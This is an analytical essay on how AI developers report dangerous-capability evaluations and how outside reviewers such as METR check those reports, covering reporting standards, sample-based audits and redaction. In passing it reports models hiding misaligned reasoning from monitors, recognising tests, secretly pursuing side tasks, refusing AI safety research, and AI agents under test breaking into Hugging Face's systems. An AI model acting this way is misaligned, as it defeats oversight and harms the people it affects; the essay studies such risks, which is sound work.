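A reporting standard specifies in advance what a report must contain, so readers can see when a required item is missing. Readers of the invented cyberattack passage can't tell from it that the developer ran a later round of tests with better tools. If a standard required a line for results under other test conditions, the developer would have to enter the 22 completed tasks, leave the line blank or write something false. Readers could ask why a line was blank, and a fact-checker could try to disprove a false entry.

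How much readers can learn from a blank depends on the form. Dhar and colleagues designed a short form called an EvalCard and filled it in for three models. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba, has "N.A." under both safety tests and outside risk assessments. Readers can see the gap, but the entry would look the same whether Alibaba had never tested the model or had kept the results to itself. Readers in Dye's version of the disclosure argument could not tell these two cases apart either. A stricter form requires the author to give a result or state that nobody ran the test.

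Different distortions call for different rules:

| Distortion | Rule that exposes it | Main source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome tests go unpublished | Register every test before it starts | Medicine |
| A flattering measure replaces the planned one | Name the main measure in advance | Medicine |
| Vague words hide the size of a danger | Tie each word to a range of probabilities | Intelligence |
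| Doubts about sources disappear | Describe the quality of the evidence | Intelligence |
| Weak test conditions understate a model's ability | State the model version, safeguards, tools and attempts | AI |
| Nobody knows what a score means | State beforehand which score would change the conclusion | AI |

### The American intelligence standard

In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq, Congress required regular checks of American intelligence assessments against standards of good analysis. The Director of National Intelligence set out these standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2007 and revised in 2015.

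ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. They must also consider alternative explanations and explain any change from earlier assessments. The remaining standards cover relevance, logic, accuracy and the use of charts and images. Under the rule on sources, the 2002 Estimate would have had to disclose how much it depended on Curveball, though following the rule would not have revealed that he was lying.

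For probabilities, analysts must use one of these terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

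The scale makes some hidden weaknesses easier to find. Suppose a conclusion needs two steps and an analyst calls each "likely", which means 55% to 80%, judging the second on the assumption that the first is right. The probability of the conclusion is then between about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and 64% (0.8 × 0.8). So it might deserve "unlikely", and a reviewer can ask the analyst to justify anything stronger.

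The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. Analysts may not put both in the same sentence. Under this rule, an AI developer who wrote "the risk is very low" would have to follow it with a separate statement of how strong the evidence is. The scale would need more steps at the bottom, because it has no term for a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

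Printing the scale somewhere in a document does little good. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people to interpret the ICD 203 terms in context. Without guidance, their interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets right after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader hovered over the term, did not help substantially.

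Published evidence on whether analysts comply is scarce, partly because compliance is hard to measure. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people grade 64 practice reports against the directive's criteria. Individual graders were unreliable even after training, but averages across several graders were consistent. The researchers therefore recommended at least three graders for each report.

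Even with written standards, official reviewers have also disagreed about a real assessment, which American agencies published in January 2017 on Russian interference in the presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2020 that it reflected proper tradecraft. In 2025, a CIA review ordered by the agency's director found several departures from the standards, including too much confidence in the judgment that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump win. The subject was politically charged during both reviews.

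### Trial registers and the CONSORT checklist

Medical researchers register a trial by posting its design and primary outcome on a public website before they enrol the first patient. Leading journals made this a condition of publication for trials that began after July 2005, and US law has required it for many trials since 2007. In the example of the 20 tests, a reader who found all 20 on a register but only ten published results would know that ten were missing, and could be as suspicious as the disclosure argument requires.

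The most striking evidence for registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

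Luck is very unlikely to explain a drop that large, but registration may explain only part of it. Kaplan and Irvin divided the trials at 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, opened. Patients in the later trials also received better standard care, which is harder for a new drug to improve on, and researchers may already have discovered the most effective treatments. Because the later trials were registered and the earlier ones could not have been, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes.

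One detail does point towards registration as the explanation. Among the later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have reported many of these trials as successes. Turner and colleagues found the same practice in articles on antidepressants.

Registration records the plan, and CONSORT, a checklist that medical editors and researchers first published in 1996, covers the write-up. The 2025 version has 30 items. Authors must report the results for every outcome they named in advance, explain any changes, and say which analyses they added later. They must also include a flow diagram showing how many patients they assessed, assigned to each treatment, lost during follow-up and analysed. An AI developer could draw a similar diagram for its test runs,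 showing how many it started, in how many the model refused or cheated, and how many it counted.

Many authors break these rules. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 new trial reports with the plans the researchers had recorded beforehand. The reports came from five leading medical journals, all listed as endorsing CONSORT, and 58 had problems that needed correcting. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added about five outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

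The law has not secured full compliance either. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in 2020 that 41% of the 4,209 trials legally due to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov had done so within the one-year deadline, and 64% had done so at all. They could count the missing results only because the register listed the trials, and nobody can make a similar count of dangerous-capability tests.

### STREAM and the Virology Capabilities Test

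*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), presents the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous-capability evaluations. They developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profit organisations and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. All the information must be in one document, so readers don't have to look for a missing comparison in someone else's paper.

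A recent report by SecureBio, a non-profit that designs biosecurity tests, is a useful case for testing the criteria. In April 2026, SecureBio had eight days to examine two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One of its benchmarks was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical virology, particularly on working out why an experiment has failed. The later version scored 52.0%, the highest SecureBio had recorded. The check below of how SecureBio presented that result is informal.

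Under STREAM's first three criteria, which concern the threat, a report should explain what ability the test measures and which kind of attacker might use it, state which scores would be strong evidence that the ability is present or absent, and print a sample question and answer with dangerous details removed. SecureBio explains that the test concentrates on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leaves out overtly hazardous material. The reported score of 52.0% is a record, but SecureBio does not include a sample question beside it or say there what score would have been reassuring. Readers therefore cannot tell how to interpret a lower score, such as 40%.

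Nine criteria cover how the test was built and marked. Every report should give the number of questions, the answer format, and the origin of the answer key with any checks on it. If people marked the answers, the report should describe who they were, how they worked and how closely they agreed. If another AI model marked them, the report should name the model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its marks with people's. The six criteria on human and AI marking don't apply to a multiple-choice test like this one.

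The answer format changed how OpenAI's earlier model o3 compared with its predecessor, o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that OpenAI had used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both models scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both on its recommended version, which requires every correct answer and is much harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling that hid the improvement.

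OpenAI had stated the format, and it could not have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 report. Still, a sentence on what the easier format might conceal would have helped. In the same report, OpenAI gave such an explanation for another test, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

Three further criteria cover the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the steps taken to bring out the model's full ability, such as prompts, tools and repeated attempts. SecureBio identifies the version as the later of its two checkpoints. It reports that OpenAI's biological content filters were off, that the model used a very high reasoning setting, and that it refused none of the virology questions. Readers would need OpenAI to tell them how closely that checkpoint resembled the released model. Anthropic removed this doubt for Claude Sonnet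 4.5 by running its final rounds of safety tests on the released version, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

For the results themselves, STREAM asks for suitable summary figures, usually the average and the highest score, along with a labelled measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions. SecureBio reports at least ten runs and adds a chart for the questions that don't involve images. It gives the score as "52.0% ± 0.3%", with no label beside it for the margin. A margin that narrow can describe only the variation between runs of the same questions. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample from all those that SecureBio might have written, the standard error is

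$\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48 / 322} \approx 0.028$

or about 2.8 percentage points, nine times as large. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who takes 0.3 for the whole uncertainty will think the test more precise than it is.

Five criteria deal with comparisons, though no single test has to meet them all. A report that compares the model with people should give their number, qualifications and scores, how they were recruited, the time and resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. A report without a human comparison should explain why and offer another comparison. SecureBio ranks the model above every expert who took the test, and warns that experts often answered only some of the questions.

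Reed and colleagues added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison showed that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model, but the model's scores still look much more worrying beside the human scores than they did alone.

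The last five criteria concern interpretation. The report should connect its conclusion to the evidence, state what results would have overturned that conclusion, predict how performance may improve over the next few months, say how long staff had to consider the results before release, and describe any important disagreements or uncertainties. SecureBio concludes that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", and says it is unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards. OpenAI decided to release the model, so only OpenAI could report how long its staff had to consider the results.

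Reed and colleagues graded the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind five of 19. None of the three companies printed a sample question, fully described how it had brought out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic used a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" for one test, and without an example, readers couldn't tell whether it tested memory or planning.

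All three graders had helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports they graded. They made their judgments more credible by having two people grade most tests separately, then discussing every result and inviting the companies to object.

STREAM covers only part of the evidence in a system card. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Experiments that measure how much AI helps people, like the laboratory trial of beginners, need additional rules, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on these experiments.

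### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

While STREAM mostly covers the test, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also covers the evaluators. An audit card records who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. For each part, the evaluators should explain their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

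Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside bodies, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what had been tested but 0.35 for access and resources. They averaged 0.15 for how the testers were selected and paid, with 17 of the 20 scoring zero. Readers of those 17 could not tell from the report whether the testers had a reason to please the developer.

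Audit cards also help when a report relies on an earlier version of a model. Evaluators should say in advance what would make their findings out of date, such as substantial further training, and whether they will repeat the test. A developer that reuses an old result after such a change would then contradict a condition stated in the original report.

*Evaluation Cards* (a separate project from Dhar's EvalCards) collects published results automatically instead of relying on companies to fill in a form. It matches the different names used for the same model or test, so that results listed under "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another, for example, end up in a single record. It also flags what is missing and shows whether a score came from the developer or an outsider and whether anyone else has reported the same measurement.

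The project covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Readers should therefore treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact", in the words of the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*.

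These figures describe AI testing in general, and most of the benchmarks have little to do with catastrophic danger. Omitting a setting is also less serious than omitting a result.

Neither system solves the problem of unreported runs. Evaluators use audit cards to describe the scope and method of their work, but readers still have to trust that the description is complete. *Evaluation Cards* covers only what people are likely to publish, and leaves pilot runs and commitments made before a test to separate registers. If a developer tested 27 snapshots and published only the lowest score, with all its settings, the record would look complete.

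### How many claims readers can check

Another way to measure incomplete reporting is to look for the evidence behind a document's claims. In *From Claims to Compliance* (2026), Mahule did this for 412 claims about safety, performance and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale based on OECD principles.

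Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% had no support, and the other 41.8% fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

The study's interval for the main figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, is almost exactly what one would get by treating the 412 claims as independent. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and an author who supports one claim well probably supports others well too. If claims from the same document have a moderate correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 31% to 45%. The conclusion that fewer than half of the claims are well supported would still hold.

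The sample matters more because developers of all sizes post model cards on Hugging Face, so the percentage may not apply to the long system cards of the largest companies. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% of the claims from the information released with them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions, and lack of access to what was tested. This was a small pilot with a different scoring method, so its lower figure does not mean that these developers are worse.

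Neither study counts omissions. A developer could improve its score by deleting its weakest claims, and a card with one well-supported positive claim and no mention of danger would get a perfect score. An unsupported claim may also be true. To find omissions, researchers need a list of what a card should include. *AI Transparency Atlas* used such a list to check 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's inner workings.

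### Complete checklists that still mislead

If the developer of the 20 tests documents its ten published results flawlessly, a reader who takes them as the whole record will still be 98% confident that the model is safe, and may trust the results more because they are so well documented. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM is a standard for the reporting, not the tests, and that a report can meet it even if its evaluations are "highly flawed".

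One of STREAM's requirements does cover more than the published tests. For full credit, a developer must describe any other important evidence behind its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented developer that tested 12 threat scenarios but could not describe them in detail. An honest developer would disclose the eight bad results here, but without a register, outsiders would not know if a dishonest one left them out.

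STREAM also asks whether the developer registered beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party, how it would interpret the results, but a developer that did not can still get full credit if it says so. Registration stops a developer from changing its criteria after seeing the results, but doesn't guarantee that the criteria are sensible. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a developer agrees to treat the risk as elevated if a model meets at least three of five conditions. If a dangerous model had a 0.5 probability of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would miss the higher rating half the time.

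The timing of registration also matters, because a developer could try a test informally, see that the model does well, and then register an easier one. Registering every improvised test, like those that Anthropic's staff ran on Claude 4, would be impractical, so a workable rule might cover only the large standard tests that support a release decision. The developer would register which model snapshot and which run will count, and later report any others it ran.

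A report with a complete body can still have an unfair summary. A report can meet STREAM's criteria anywhere in the document, so they would not have required Anthropic to include the sevenfold finding about Mythos 5 in its executive summary. In medicine, CONSORT has a separate checklist for abstracts, which requires them to give the result for the primary outcome. A similar rule for system cards could require the summary to include the most worrying result for each threat.

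The opening summary of SecureBio's report contains a small omission of this kind, which makes the results look more alarming. It states that GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. A chart caption in the report mentions an exception, an expert who answered only two questions in their own field. The exception hardly matters, but someone who read only the summary would not know about it.

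### Adoption by AI developers

Most large developers publish model or system cards, which McCaslin and colleagues call the most widely adopted form of documentation. No major developer appears to have publicly committed to meeting STREAM, Audit Cards or Evaluation Cards in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met some of STREAM's criteria before it existed. Each reported useful details that the others left out, so they could improve their reports considerably by copying one another.

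Adoption may be slow partly because of the work involved. *Evaluation Cards* notes that checklists have rarely caught on because developers must re-enter what they have written elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce the burden with a three-page template, and found that a few sentences could satisfy many of the criteria. They also let developers withhold dangerous details without losing credit if an independent body sees those details and vouches for the relevant point in the report.

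Developers also face less pressure than medical researchers. A journal can refuse to publish a trial that wasn't registered, so researchers who need the publication will usually register. An AI company publishes its own system card, so no editor can reject it.

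## What external reviews and audits can detect

Outsiders can look beyond a system card by questioning the developer's argument, testing the model themselves, or comparing the developer's records with a list of requirements. People loosely call all three auditing, but each detects different faults.

### Reviews, assessments and audits

In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer reported that its model succeeded at 6 of 40 cyberattack tasks but left out a later round in which the model had better tools and completed 22.

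External reviewers examine the developer's own report, often with an unredacted copy and a chance to ask questions. They might notice that the tools were basic and ask whether anyone had tried better ones, and an honest answer would reveal the later round. If they don't ask, they may approve the passage, since every sentence in it is true.

In an independent assessment, outsiders choose their own questions and run new tests. With good tools, they might get the model to complete about 22 tasks and warn readers, without ever learning that the developer had already got the same result. But outsiders usually know the model less well than its developers do, and if their tools were poor, their results would seem to confirm the lower score.

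In an audit, outsiders check the developer's work against stated criteria and can open the underlying records. If the criteria require a report to account for every run of a cyberattack test, the auditors can compare the report with the log and find the missing round. They need not read everything. In the example of the 20 tests, the log would show ten unpublished tests, eight of them with bad results. An auditor who opened two of those ten at random would find at least one bad result with a probability of

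$1 - \frac{2}{10} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 98\%$

A reviewer who saw only the ten published results would find no bad ones, however carefully she read. Random sampling is less likely to find bad results when they are rare. If ten of 1,000 runs ended in a complete attack, an auditor who checked 50 of them at random would have only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one attack.

### METR's October 2025 review

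The fullest public record of external review comes from METR's work on three of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic wrote the first, a pilot covering its summer 2025 models, as practice for duties it might later have under its policy, and published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

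For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the staff review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, called an assurance checklist. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or similar behaviour in its reasoning. This matters because such penalties may teach a model to hide it.

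Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This answer already sounded satisfactory, but METR asked for the evidence behind it, which led Anthropic to look further. Anthropic found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. It apparently hadn't known about the mistake before METR asked.

METR also judged what Anthropic had cut from the public version, using four criteria:

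- Scope: what kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
- Justification: did METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public?
- Balance: did the cuts weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness?
- Materiality: did any of the cuts bear on METR's own disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted details about how much the models differed in capability, because METR's conclusion depended on them. Anthropic then told readers what kind of estimate METR had seen, without giving the figures.

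METR's criterion for materiality is narrower than whether a redaction would change a reasonable reader's mind. A redacted fact that persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic would not meet the criterion because it would not bear on any disagreement, even though readers without it would have less reason to agree. METR went beyond the wording of its criterion when it flagged the details about capability.

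For each major claim, METR separately rated how adequate the information was, how rigorous the analysis was, and how much it agreed with the claim. Separate ratings are useful because a developer can present its evidence fairly, reason badly from it, and still reach the right answer. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, and might recognise tests in the same way. METR therefore thought Anthropic had been too confident in its alignment tests and in monitoring what the model wrote.

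Anthropic and METR exchanged drafts for about two months. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues and the published one lists 12, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime by addressing some of METR's points.

### Facts shared in private

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same criteria and ratings to a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

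METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It rated the information sufficient but found significant problems with the analysis. The model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests.

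Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some answers contained facts that were not in the report. METR wrote that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts. The four criteria therefore covered only the marked cuts, and nobody systematically checked the facts that Anthropic never put in the draft.

METR mentioned some of these facts in its review. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan failed on 4% of them, but staff checked that the unscanned ones seemed no worse than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task. It said the model was probably worse at this than the published scores suggested, so the report had overstated this risk. METR became slightly less worried about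 that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

METR sometimes withdrew an objection because of a private answer that it did not share with readers. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models had, and it dropped the point after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but can't judge it for themselves.

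METR reviewed the draft it received in February and the March revision, in which Anthropic had resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the February draft because it describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Someone who read only the later review would underestimate how much the outside review had changed the report.

### The survey of 16 staff

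METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines the survey of 16 staff that Anthropic's February report relied on to call the risk from automated research very low. It covers the survey in enough detail to distinguish between a factual error, weak support and selective presentation.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its surrounding tools and software. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the last five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

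That statement was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had also written in its March review that all five changed their answers to no. It had no means of checking this count, and corrected it only after Anthropic shared more about the follow-up.

Even with a correct count, the survey would have been weak support for the conclusion, because the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box. Anthropic could then truthfully have reported that nobody thought the model more likely than not to meet the threshold, though few people would call a 40% chance very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately,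 based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers.

The argument around the survey also had gaps. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other field without explicitly arguing that AI research would become dangerous first. A model might also speed up AI research dramatically while people still chose its direction, so ruling out *full* automation does not rule out the danger.

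Selective presentation played a smaller part. Anthropic left the word "modest" out of the Risk Report, which made the result sound slightly stronger, because larger improvements might have changed some people's answers. It had also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. If three people had misread the question in each direction, this would have corrected the three answers that overstated the model's abilities and left the three that understated them. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording, which asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", might have nudged people towards low answers.

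METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest", so it wrote a second version of its review assuming those changes. In that version, METR rates the information as sufficient but still finds the evidence inadequate for the conclusion.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic published its conclusion, so METR's agreement does little to show that Anthropic had good enough grounds in February.

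Anthropic may have had stronger evidence for its conclusion than it published. It privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR counted these as meaningful further evidence of low risk, but not enough by themselves for it to call the risk very low. METR saw only part of what Anthropic knew, so readers can't tell whether the company's full evidence supported its conclusion.

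### The Frontier Risk Report

A reviewer starts from the developer's questions, but METR chose its own for its *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May 2026. It asked whether AI agents could intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them, and divided the evidence into what the agents could do, why they might try, and what opportunities they had. Under negotiated agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work, more than 20 times as many people as Anthropic had surveyed about Opus 4.6.

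METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, but had no other editorial control.

These terms protect METR's conclusions better than they protect its evidence. Suppose METR's view of a company rests on ten non-public facts, six reassuring and four worrying, and the company approves only the six for publication. METR could still write that it was worried, but the facts it published would all be reassuring. It would have to tell readers that it was relying on evidence it could not publish, and they would have to decide how much to trust it. The terms would allow this, but that is not evidence that any of the four companies did it.

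### Access, editing and payment

Outsiders can work inside a company only if it lets them in. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to ask for an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so for the one published in August. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

The company also controls how quickly investigators receive evidence. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they needed six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A report written after the planned two days might have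 described every transcript they had seen accurately and still given a false picture of the incident.

Developers can also influence how outside evaluators present their findings. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator's report can therefore have the same faults of emphasis as a system card, even though the evaluator isn't selling a model.

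Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both of METR's 2026 reviews but did not use it. The only change was that METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. If developers can veto reviews, readers see only the reviews that developers allow. METR did have permission to say throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if a vetoed review never appeared, and a suspicious reader could have taken its absence as bad news.

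Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are a more familiar worry. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR takes no payment for assessing risk, although companies give it free access to their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. By contrast, Anthropic will directly fund evaluations by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has also run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, the article reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Readers should know about such ties when they decide how much Faculty's approval is worth, although the ties do not prove that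 Faculty will soften its findings.

### Evidence the reviewer has never heard of

Omissions are hardest for outsiders to catch when nobody outside the company knows the results exist. Reviewers can address this by requiring the developer to confirm that it has left nothing out. METR's 2025 checklist included a statement that researchers knew of no other essential information about the upper limits of the model's dangerous abilities that had been withheld from METR. A developer that had dropped a bad result from its report would have to lie to confirm that item, and laws against false statements might then apply. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers don't know which items the company confirmed.

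The person who fills in a checklist may not know everything, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and allowed METR to approach other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

One interview can't establish much. Suppose that a fifth of the relevant staff know of a bad result and would mention it. A single interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 20% chance of bringing it out, while ten interviews have a chance of

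$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$

If the developer chooses who gives the interviews, the chance may be much lower.

Employees must also feel free to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, interviews at OpenAI will reveal less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

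An auditor who samples a developer's test log cannot find runs that nobody logged, so she needs a separate measure of how much testing took place, such as the bill for computing time. If the logged tests account for only 70% of the computing time that the developer spent on testing, she can ask about the other 30%. This comparison would still miss an informal trial on an engineer's own machine, or a doubt that someone raised in a meeting and nobody wrote down.

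### Assurance levels and Illinois's audit duty

Readers who know that outsiders checked a report still need to know how thorough the check was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

METR's reviews probably belong near the lower end of such a scale. METR wrote that in its October 2025 review it often had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. Such reviews could still catch honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's first answer about training pressure. Much misleading reporting requires no intent to deceive, so even modest assurance is worth having.

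Publishing the level of review would add a caveat to a company's claim that it was reviewed. Readers who see "Outside experts reviewed our evidence" may think the experts went through the company's files. If the experts had only read a draft and asked questions, readers would know this from the published level.

So far these arrangements have been voluntary. Under SB 315, Illinois will require large developers to undergo outside audits from 2028. The audit criteria will determine what those audits detect. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety policy, and that policy does not require it to report every relevant test, the invented developer could pass without publishing its later round. An auditor with the right to see the test log and a duty to report material omissions would be much more likely to expose this one.

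### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this because outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

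Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Amodei had said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, mainly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

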